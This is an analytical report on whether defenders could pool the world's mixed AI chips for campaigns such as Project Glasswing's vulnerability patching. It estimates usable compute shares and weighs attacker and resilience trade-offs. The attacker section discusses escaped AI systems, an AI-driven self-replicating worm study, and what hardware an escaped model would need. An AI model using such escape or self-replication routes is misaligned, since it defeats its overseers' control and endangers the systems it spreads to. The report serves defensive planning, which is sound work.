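The claim that defenders need one system is the weakest part of the argument, because "one system" is ambiguous. The phrase fits a single computation running on different kinds of chips, but defenders could also run separate copies of one model, which exchange nothing while they work, or have providers run their own models and share only a list of tasks.

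Project Glasswing is a good test of what a real defensive campaign needs. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to fix critical software before attackers could use AI to exploit it. About 50 partners received access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly because the model lacked strong enough safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, and most found hundreds each in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Its agents did not need to exchange data with another partner's agents, so each partner's agents could have run on different kinds of chips.

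A defensive effort can also use different models. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But the choice of model can matter a great deal. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two searches covered different versions and may have differed in effort, so the model may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still large enough that organisers would want to run the strongest model on as many chips as possible. That requires porting it to each software stack, which is much easier than making different kinds of chips share a computation.

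Porting to a different chip family takes too long only for some models. Claude already runs on three families, and engineers could probably get a slow version of a familiar open-weight model running on a new chip family within days. Porting may take too long for a private model with unusual kernels.

Crises also vary in length. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and finders conventionally wait 90 days before publishing the details. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day wait for serious flaws from January 2027. Either wait leaves time for many software ports. But if attackers were already exploiting newly found flaws, the first few days might matter most, and organisers would have to rely on ports prepared in advance.

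### How far defensive work divides

The pessimistic conclusion depends on the kind of work:

| Work | Pieces that can run separately | Suitable way of pooling | Likely limits besides compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning and patching code | projects, files, suspected flaws | one model, many fleets | people to check and install fixes |
| Proving software correct | libraries, entry points, intermediate theorems | separate models, one aim | deciding what to prove |
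| Watching networks | organisations and sites | separate models, one aim | response time, access to private data |
| Testing candidate medicines | molecules | one model, many fleets | laboratory and clinical tests |
| Training a new defensive model | practice attempts, but not the training itself | one computation, preferably on one type of chip | size of the largest cluster |

### Scanning and patching code

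The search for flaws is easy to split up, but Glasswing shows how quickly the rest of the process can fall behind. Separately from its partners' work, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical.

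Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The number patched was low partly because most of the reports were still within the 90-day window. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts flaws of every severity and lists 1,596 reported to 281 projects, with 97 patched. Glasswing later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

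The backlog has grown since then. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes after seven months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of reported findings at 37,966. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded only 15 more fixes. At the end of November, EconoTimes gave a more favourable count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, or about 12%. The two counts seem to cover different sets of findings.

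More compute for finding flaws would do little to get them fixed sooner. Suppose finding a flaw takes one day of computing, and checking and patching it takes people 14 days. Doubling the compute would shorten the process from 15 days to 14.5. If maintainers were already working at full capacity, it wouldn't produce any extra patches.

Compute could be more useful after the search than during it. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among the findings and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Agents could spend more effort reproducing each flaw, looking for earlier reports of it and testing a patch before asking a volunteer to read a report, and this work can be divided as easily as the search.

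The shortage of people is also less severe when organisations fix their own code. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and the companies that patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks were working on their own software. Hospitals and banks run both their own software and open-source libraries that volunteers maintain, so a campaign for them would involve both kinds of code.

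### Proving software correct

A formal proof can show that a program safely handles every input of a given kind, whereas a test can show this for only one input. A proof can therefore rule out a whole class of flaws without anyone having to find each one. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the proofs apply to compiled code, the form a processor actually runs, and Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

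The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 entry points, the places where OSS-Fuzz feeds data into a library (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). That is an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point. Organisers could give each entry point to a different fleet.

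A single proof can be divided further. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of one every 32 seconds. If each took an agent ten minutes, about 19 agents would have been working at once on average. Some theorems depend on others, but an agent can assume a result that another agent is still trying to prove, provided both use exactly the same statement of it.

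Proofs are particularly suitable for a pool of different models because a proof checker, an ordinary program that verifies each step, accepts a valid proof whichever model or chip produced it. A weaker model will fail more often and waste compute, but the checker will reject its mistakes. Organisers would still have to agree on a common proof language and on what to prove.

The October proofs guarantee only that a program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a Linux system with a RISC-V processor. Most servers and phones use other processor designs, so defenders would need to extend the proofs before relying on them there. That would take a lot of work, most of which could run on separate fleets.

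### Networks, medicines and new models

Each organisation can monitor its own network with its own model and needs to share only short warnings about attacks it has seen. At a bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This kind of work has to be fast. Quilici and colleagues say that most production systems for agents start answering within 0.2 to 5 seconds for 90% of requests. Code scanning can take much longer, so it can use setups that are too slow for network monitoring.

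In a pandemic, defenders might use AI to look for medicines. A program that predicts how well a molecule will bind to a target can score each molecule separately, so defenders could split millions of candidates across many fleets. But these programs are often specialised scientific software, and having Claude or Kimi K3 running on a chip doesn't help to port them. Researchers would also have to make the best candidates and test them in the laboratory and then in people, which usually takes far longer than the computing.

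Training a new defensive model is the hardest work to split across providers, and the only kind in the table that needs something close to a single system. Defenders could avoid most of this problem by giving an existing model better tools and instructions. Anthropic has shared the tools and instructions that it and its Glasswing partners developed, including software that maps a body of code, starts several scanning agents and sorts their findings.

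### A formula for the usable share

For separate copies of one model, the usable share is a sum over fleets:

usable share = sum of (s × p × f × e)

- s is the fleet's share of the world's nominal compute.
- p is 1 if engineers have the model working on that fleet in time, and 0 if they don't.
- f is the fraction of the fleet, measured by compute, that can hold the model.
- e is the useful work the fleet does per nominal operation, relative to a reference fleet.

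Fleets that share a software stack can be grouped, since one port works for all of them. Because e is relative, the formula leaves out losses that affect every chip equally.

The following values are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula works. Nvidia is the reference fleet and p is 1 throughout.

| Fleets | s | f | e | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 0.60 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 42% | 42% |
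| TPU | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 16% | 58% |
| All others | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11% | 69% |

A model that ran only on Nvidia GPUs could use 42% of the total. A TPU port would raise this to 58%, and ports to everything else would raise it to 69%. Of the missing 31 percentage points, 18 come from Nvidia chips that are too small for the model. Inefficient software and hardware on the other fleets account for much less of the gap.

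### Replacing the assumptions with estimates

Published figures can replace some of these assumptions. For the hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights at 8 bits, reasonable values for today's stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents are:

| Fleets | s | f | e | Contribution if ported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 49.5% |
| TPU | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14.4% |
| AMD | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.5% |
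| Trainium | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.035 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Total | 1.00 | | | about 69% |

The total happens to match the example. The decimals let readers follow the sums and don't imply that anyone knows the values that precisely.

The shares of compute are the most reliable input. They come from Epoch AI's totals for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* likewise puts Nvidia's share at over 60%. TPU shipments have since grown quickly, but TPUs' share of total compute has probably changed little. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom reached 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 by shipping 65% more chips than in the second and shifting to more powerful ones. If all makers kept to the earlier trend, they added about 9 million H100-equivalents that quarter,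 and TPUs provided a little over a fifth of that.

The fraction of Nvidia chips that can hold the model is less certain. If Nvidia still provides 66% of 40 million H100-equivalents, its chips make up about 26 million. Hopper and older GPUs, which can't hold the model, account for 4.9 million of these. B200s in small servers, which can't hold it either, could account for up to 4 million more, though nobody outside the industry knows how many there are. The fraction is therefore between 66% and 81%, and the table uses 75%.

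These figures would also apply to a real frontier model. Quilici and colleagues put Claude Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 1.5 TB, which fills or exceeds the memory of a B200 server, a standard Trainium2 server or a server of eight AMD MI300Xs. Nearly the same chips would therefore be ruled out as for a model with 2 trillion weights at 8 bits.

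For the other fleets, f is based mainly on the age of the chips. The oldest TPUs account for about 0.5 million of at least 7 million H100-equivalents. AMD's MI300 series would make up about 40% of AMD's compute if AMD has kept its share of the world total. The older Ascend 910B made up about 30% of Huawei's compute at the end of 2025. The value for Trainium is a guess, because Epoch AI's table doesn't separate small servers from large ones.

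The values of e are the least reliable inputs. The 0.8 for TPUs accounts for the slow FP8 arithmetic of the v5p and v6e, on the assumption that TPUs are otherwise as efficient as Nvidia's chips. The values for AMD, Trainium and Huawei are judgements. AMD's measured results on agent sessions ranged from slightly better than Nvidia's to over 20 times worse, depending on the model and the software.

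With these inputs, the answer depends mostly on which ports exist:

| Model and ports | Usable share |
|---|---|
| TPU only | 14% |
| Nvidia only | 50% |
| Nvidia and AMD, as for many open-weight models | 52% |
| Nvidia, TPU and Trainium, as for Claude | 65% |
| All five | 69% |

The pessimistic argument holds for a model that runs only on TPUs, at least until engineers port it. But a model that runs only on Nvidia GPUs can already use half of the total compute.

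### Which inputs matter most

Each case below changes one input, starting from the case where a model with all five ports could use 69% of the total. The results show where better preparation or better data would make the most difference.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| No Nvidia port | 20% |
| A larger model that fits on only 40% of Nvidia's compute | 46% |
| No TPU port | 55% |
| TPU port runs at a fifth of Nvidia's efficiency | 58% |
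| AMD port runs at a twentieth of Nvidia's efficiency | 67% |
| No Huawei port | 68% |
| A smaller model that fits on 99% of Nvidia's compute | 85% |

The Nvidia port matters most, and a model without one would be an odd choice for a campaign. The model's size matters next most. Moving from a model that fits on 40% of Nvidia's compute to one that fits on 99% adds 39 percentage points to the share of total compute the effort could use, more than all the other fleets contribute together. The 40% figure only illustrates what might happen with, say, 10 trillion weights, since the number of Nvidia GPUs in large racks isn't public.

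A smaller model is only worth using if it is nearly as good as the larger one. Suppose it can use 85% of the world's compute instead of 69%, but finds 30% fewer flaws per unit of compute. It would then find about as many flaws as the larger model would with 60% of the world's compute, so the larger model would be the better choice. Organisers could also run the larger model wherever it fits and the smaller one on the remaining chips.

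AMD's software hardly affects the total, although it has received more attention than any other part of this problem. AMD makes so few of the world's chips that even a 20-fold disadvantage reduces the total by only about 2 percentage points. The disadvantage would matter much more to a campaign that relied on an owner with many AMD GPUs.

The formula probably exaggerates the loss from leaving out older chips. The growth figures in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* suggest that each H100-equivalent added over the year did about 2.25 times as much agentic work as the average one already installed. If the same ratio applies between Blackwell and Hopper, the 4.9 million H100-equivalents of Hopper and older GPUs make up 19% of Nvidia's nominal compute but only about 9% of its capacity for running agents. Treating these GPUs as useless is also too pessimistic. Quilici and colleagues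 found that H200s could serve DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is somewhat smaller than Kimi K3, to a few users at a time about as cheaply as B200s could. Running Kimi K3 on Hopper GPUs would require new kernels that spread the model over 32 of them.

All these shares are upper limits that account only for hardware and software. A share of 65% would come to about 26 million H100-equivalents, but only if every owner stopped all other work on those chips. Spare capacity is likely to be scarce, since Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If owners gave up a tenth of those chips, the same campaign would get 2.6 million H100-equivalents. That is still more than twice what Anthropic's million Trainium2 chips and all the AMD GPUs delivered by the end of 2025 could together provide if half of them were free.

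### If each provider runs its own model

Providers who run their own models have already fitted and tuned them for their chips, so p, f and e are all close to 1. The limit is the number of providers with a good model. The five leading developers used about 30% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and together would contribute at most that share.

Other owners could join by running open-weight models that suit their chips. The formula then needs another factor, q, for how much a unit of work by each model is worth compared with the best model's:

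usable share = sum of (s × p × f × e × q)

Suppose owners could put 90% of the world's compute to work in this way. Their combined effort would match the 65% from a single strong model if q averaged 0.72. If the average were lower, the organisers would do better to run the strong model on fewer chips.

The value of q depends on the task. For proofs it might be fairly high, because a checker rejects all the invalid ones and a weaker model can take the easier theorems. For finding subtle flaws it could be very low. If Mozilla had spent equal effort on both of its searches, the results would put q for Claude Opus 4.6 below 0.1 relative to Mythos Preview. Overlap also lowers q, because a flaw found by two models is worth no more than a flaw found by one. Dividing the code among providers avoids duplicates, but then only one model searches each part.

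Organisers could combine the two approaches. If the strongest model used 65% of the world's compute and other models used another 25% with an average q of 0.5, the total would be about 78%. The weaker models could check whether reported flaws are real, remove duplicates and test patches, tasks for which Glasswing has been short of capacity.

### If the effort is one training run

For a single training run, contributions from separate fleets don't add up. The run gets roughly what the best single cluster can provide:

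usable share = largest value of (s × p × f × e) for any one cluster

Here s, the cluster's share of the world's compute, is small. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that more than 60 very large data centres, including some still under construction, have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. The average site therefore has at most 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.5% of the world total. A site ten times as large would have only about 4.5%.

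Training is the one case in which the pessimistic argument may overestimate the usable compute, because a single run might not be able to use a provider's whole fleet. Google's TPUs, for example, are spread across many sites. Training methods that exchange data less often could combine several sites with the same type of chip, and a run that used every suitable TPU could in principle reach 14% of the world's compute. However, researchers have tested these methods only on much smaller models.

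The main limit is that the world's accelerators are spread across hundreds of data centres with slow links between them, which would be true even if every one were an identical Nvidia GPU. Clusters that mix chip types have kept most of their chips' combined speed in tests of about 1,000 chips, so mixing types would help mainly where one site, or a few neighbouring sites, had several kinds.

Reinforcement learning could use more of the total because other fleets can generate the attempts that the model learns from. If generating them took four times as much compute as the training itself, a cluster with 2% of the world's compute could train on attempts generated by another 8%, provided those fleets had working ports of the model.

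## How mixed hardware affects attackers and resilience

Chip differences matter to defenders mainly because defenders want a large share of the world's compute. Attackers who use stolen or rented machines, whether criminal groups or AI systems that have escaped their developers' control, face the same incompatibilities. But they often need much less compute and can limit themselves to the most common kind of chip.

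### Why attackers can ignore most kinds of chip

If attackers took control of 1% of every type of chip, they would get 400,000 of today's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents, including about 260,000 from Nvidia chips. If their software ran only on Nvidia GPUs, they would lose about a third of the total, the same proportion that defenders with Nvidia-only software would lose. The loss matters more to defenders because they have to check as much code as possible, while attackers need only a few unfixed flaws. For finding those flaws, 260,000 H100-equivalents would still be an enormous amount of compute.

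Some attacks could run on a single type of chip with ordinary amounts of memory. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an AI-driven worm, which copies itself from machine to machine and uses an open-weight model that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. They tested it on an isolated laboratory network with no active defences, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a worm would spread through a well-protected data centre.

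The researchers used only two types of GPU, both from Nvidia. They estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years and that most of these could hold the model. The shipment estimate is probably too high because they based it on Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes networking equipment. Epoch AI's counts add up to about 7.7 million Hopper, Blackwell and A100-type GPUs by late October 2025. An attacker limited to Nvidia GPUs would still have millions of potential targets.

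Many harmful uses of AI need very little hardware. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns that used models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Ten Nvidia V100 GPUs, which date from 2017, could supply more compute than the highest estimate for any of the campaigns. Puri acknowledges that models this small may not yet be good enough for all of these campaigns.

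Attackers can also avoid hardware differences by stealing access to a model that someone else runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a criminal market in stolen credentials for AI services. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports that one group made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. The thieves didn't need to know which chips processed the requests. But the provider can end the theft by cancelling the credentials, so stolen access is less useful to an AI system trying to stay beyond anyone's control.

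Other attackers run their own models on stolen hardware. 龙, in *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, relays a *Financial Times* interview in which John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said criminals and state-backed hackers were doing this on companies' cloud servers. Hultquist was mainly concerned that attackers get the compute cheaply while defenders pay full price.

### Where mixed hardware hurts attackers more

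Attackers can't ask a chipmaker's engineers for help, and they may lose a machine at any moment. Like defenders, they can use AI to port software, but they still need time on the actual chips to test the result. The machines they capture may also have different drivers and libraries, even if the chips are identical.

Guan and colleagues measured part of this difficulty in a separate test on machines with GPUs, where the worm installed and started its own copy of the model in 68.8% of 32 attempts. When it could use a model running elsewhere, it copied itself in 93.8% of attempts. The researchers attribute most of the gap to installing and configuring the model's software, and expect that better preparation would close much of it. All the GPUs came from Nvidia, so the test doesn't show how much harder it would be to move to another maker's chips.

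Model size is a bigger obstacle. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 TB at 4 bits per weight, more than two H100 servers can hold. An escaped AI system of that size would need a B300 server, a large rack, or several smaller servers with fast links between them. It couldn't run at a useful speed on thousands of single GPUs scattered across the internet. This limits where it could go, and the owners of suitable machines are easier to warn than everyone who owns a computer with a GPU.

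That protection may not last. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) argues that each new generation of models brings self-replication closer to running on cheap, widely available hardware. Puri found that the model size needed to reach a fixed score on one benchmark fell about tenfold in a year. If the size needed for frontier abilities fell at the same rate, which nobody has shown, the equivalent of a model that needs 1.5 TB of memory today would fit in 80 GB in about 15 months.

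### Flaws that many chips share

A fleet that runs one maker's software can fail all at once. In July 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use GPUs. A malicious container could take full control of its server and expose other customers' data and models there. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* calls this a systemic risk to AI services. Nvidia has since fixed the flaw.

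Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025). This figure counts customers' cloud setups, which can contain one GPU or thousands, so it can't be converted into a share of the world's compute. The affected share of compute is at most about two thirds, which is Nvidia's share, because other makers' chips don't use the toolkit.

In a more recent case, the South Korean company NHN Cloud disclosed a break-in at the National AI Data Center in Gwangju on 6 December 2026. The center serves about 200 institutions and companies. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*, reports that an attacker used a flaw in an Nvidia driver to break into a container and then reached the hypervisors, the software that divides physical servers among customers. NHN Cloud found malware but had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

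According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, NHN Cloud has not said which driver, version or flaw was involved, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how many other data centres are at risk. 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* reports that NHN Cloud bought most of its AI chips from Nvidia and the rest from Intel and from British and Korean companies. If investigators publish what happened to the servers with other chips, the case could become a rare real-world test of whether mixed hardware improves resilience.

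Such flaws are common. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws on 30 September, 98 of them in its GPU driver. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that the fixes covered three older generations, Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, and included data-centre cards. Owning several generations of Nvidia GPU therefore gives little protection against a driver flaw. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that Nvidia had disclosed 14 flaws, one critical, in server-management software a week earlier.

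### How much protection variety gives

A flaw in Nvidia's driver shouldn't affect a TPU. If such a flaw forced owners to shut down every Nvidia GPU while they patched it, a model that ran only on Nvidia GPUs would have no compute. A model that also ran on TPUs and Trainium could still use about 16% of the world's compute, or 6.4 million H100-equivalents.

Variety doesn't reduce the average loss, however. Suppose each software stack had a 5% chance of a disabling fault during a crisis, and the faults were independent:

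| | One common stack | Today's five main stacks | Five stacks of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of compute lost | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of losing some compute | 5% | 23% | 23% |
| Chance of losing more than half | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of losing everything | 5% | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 3 million |

Today's mix of hardware nearly rules out a total loss of compute, but it doesn't reduce the chance of losing more than half, because Nvidia alone provides about two thirds. Growth in TPUs or Trainium would improve resilience more than another small chipmaker would.

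The second row shows a drawback of mixed hardware. If a developer copies a secret model to five fleets, a thief needs to break into only one of them. Using more fleets therefore protects the campaign against interruption but makes the weights easier to steal.

Faults are also unlikely to be fully independent, because different chips often run the same higher-level software. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign in which criminals hijacked computing clusters through a flaw in Ray, an open-source framework that distributes AI work across machines. Ray supports accelerators from several makers, so buying different chips would not have removed the flaw. Cyber Security News reports that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, which is not the number hijacked.

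Separately written programs can also fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than if their faults had been independent. No comparable study covers accelerator drivers or compilers.

### The case for common standards

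Supporters of common standards want owners to be able to mix suppliers and move software between them. Their projects deal with different parts of the problem:

| Project | What it standardises | Supporters include |
|---|---|---|
| UALink | fast links within a scale-up domain | AMD, Amazon, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft |
| Ultra Ethernet | the scale-out network | AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Meta, Microsoft |
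| OpenXLA | compilers for several types of chip | Google, AMD, Amazon, Intel, Meta, Nvidia |

UALink's first specification, from April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one domain. UALink competes with Nvidia's NVLink. Nvidia began opening NVLink to some other companies' chips in 2025 while keeping control of the technology.

The networking standards would mainly help with training on mixed chips, where chips from different makers would still need a common communication library. Open compilers matter more for a patching campaign because they make porting easier, though each chip still needs its own tuned kernels.

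Common software could also be safer in one respect, because more engineers would test the same code and defenders would have fewer programs to inspect and patch. A small chipmaker's private stack may contain serious undiscovered flaws because few people have looked for them.

### The case for separate stacks

The main commercial argument for separate stacks is that a company can design its chips, links and software together, as Nvidia and Google do. A standard has to suit many companies, so it can be slow to support a new number format or a new kind of link. Chipmakers also have an interest in keeping customers on their own software, which is a reason to check their performance claims against benchmarks.

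In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security experts argued that the dominance of Microsoft's software left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks. The argument applies to accelerators because one flaw in a dominant stack could be worth a great deal to attackers, giving them good reason to spend more on finding it.

Governments may want separate stacks for political reasons. A country that depends on a foreign company's chips could lose access to new chips or software updates in a dispute. Chinese support for Huawei's CANN makes sense for this reason, even if it makes pooling harder.

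### Weighing reach against resilience

Going roughly by the earlier estimates, if a common software stack removed every software loss but left memory limits and slow number formats in place, a model with 2 trillion weights could use at most about 72% of the world's compute. That compares with 65% for a model with Claude's ports and 50% for one that runs only on Nvidia GPUs, so most of the benefit would go to models that developers haven't yet ported.

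With a 5% chance of a disabling fault in each stack, the common stack would provide 68% on average and Claude's three stacks 62%. The averages would be equal if the common stack's fault risk rose to about 14%, nearly three times that of each separate stack. Below that level, the common stack should be the better choice if only average output matters, but there is good reason to use separate stacks if the campaign must never stop completely.

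Nobody has measured these fault probabilities or how much a common standard would change them. Nobody has published a measurement of how much mixed hardware slows real attackers, either. The evidence shows that serious shared flaws exist and that attackers use stolen AI compute, but the size of the trade-off is still open to debate.

Companies can combine standardisation with diversity by sharing a standard but not code. If several companies write their own software for the same network specification, a mistake in one company's program affects only its customers, though a mistake in the specification can affect everyone. A shared compiler is riskier because the same faulty code can reach every type of chip. Organisers whose model already runs on two large stacks could get much of the benefit of both approaches by giving each stack its own administrators and credentials and updating one before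 the other.
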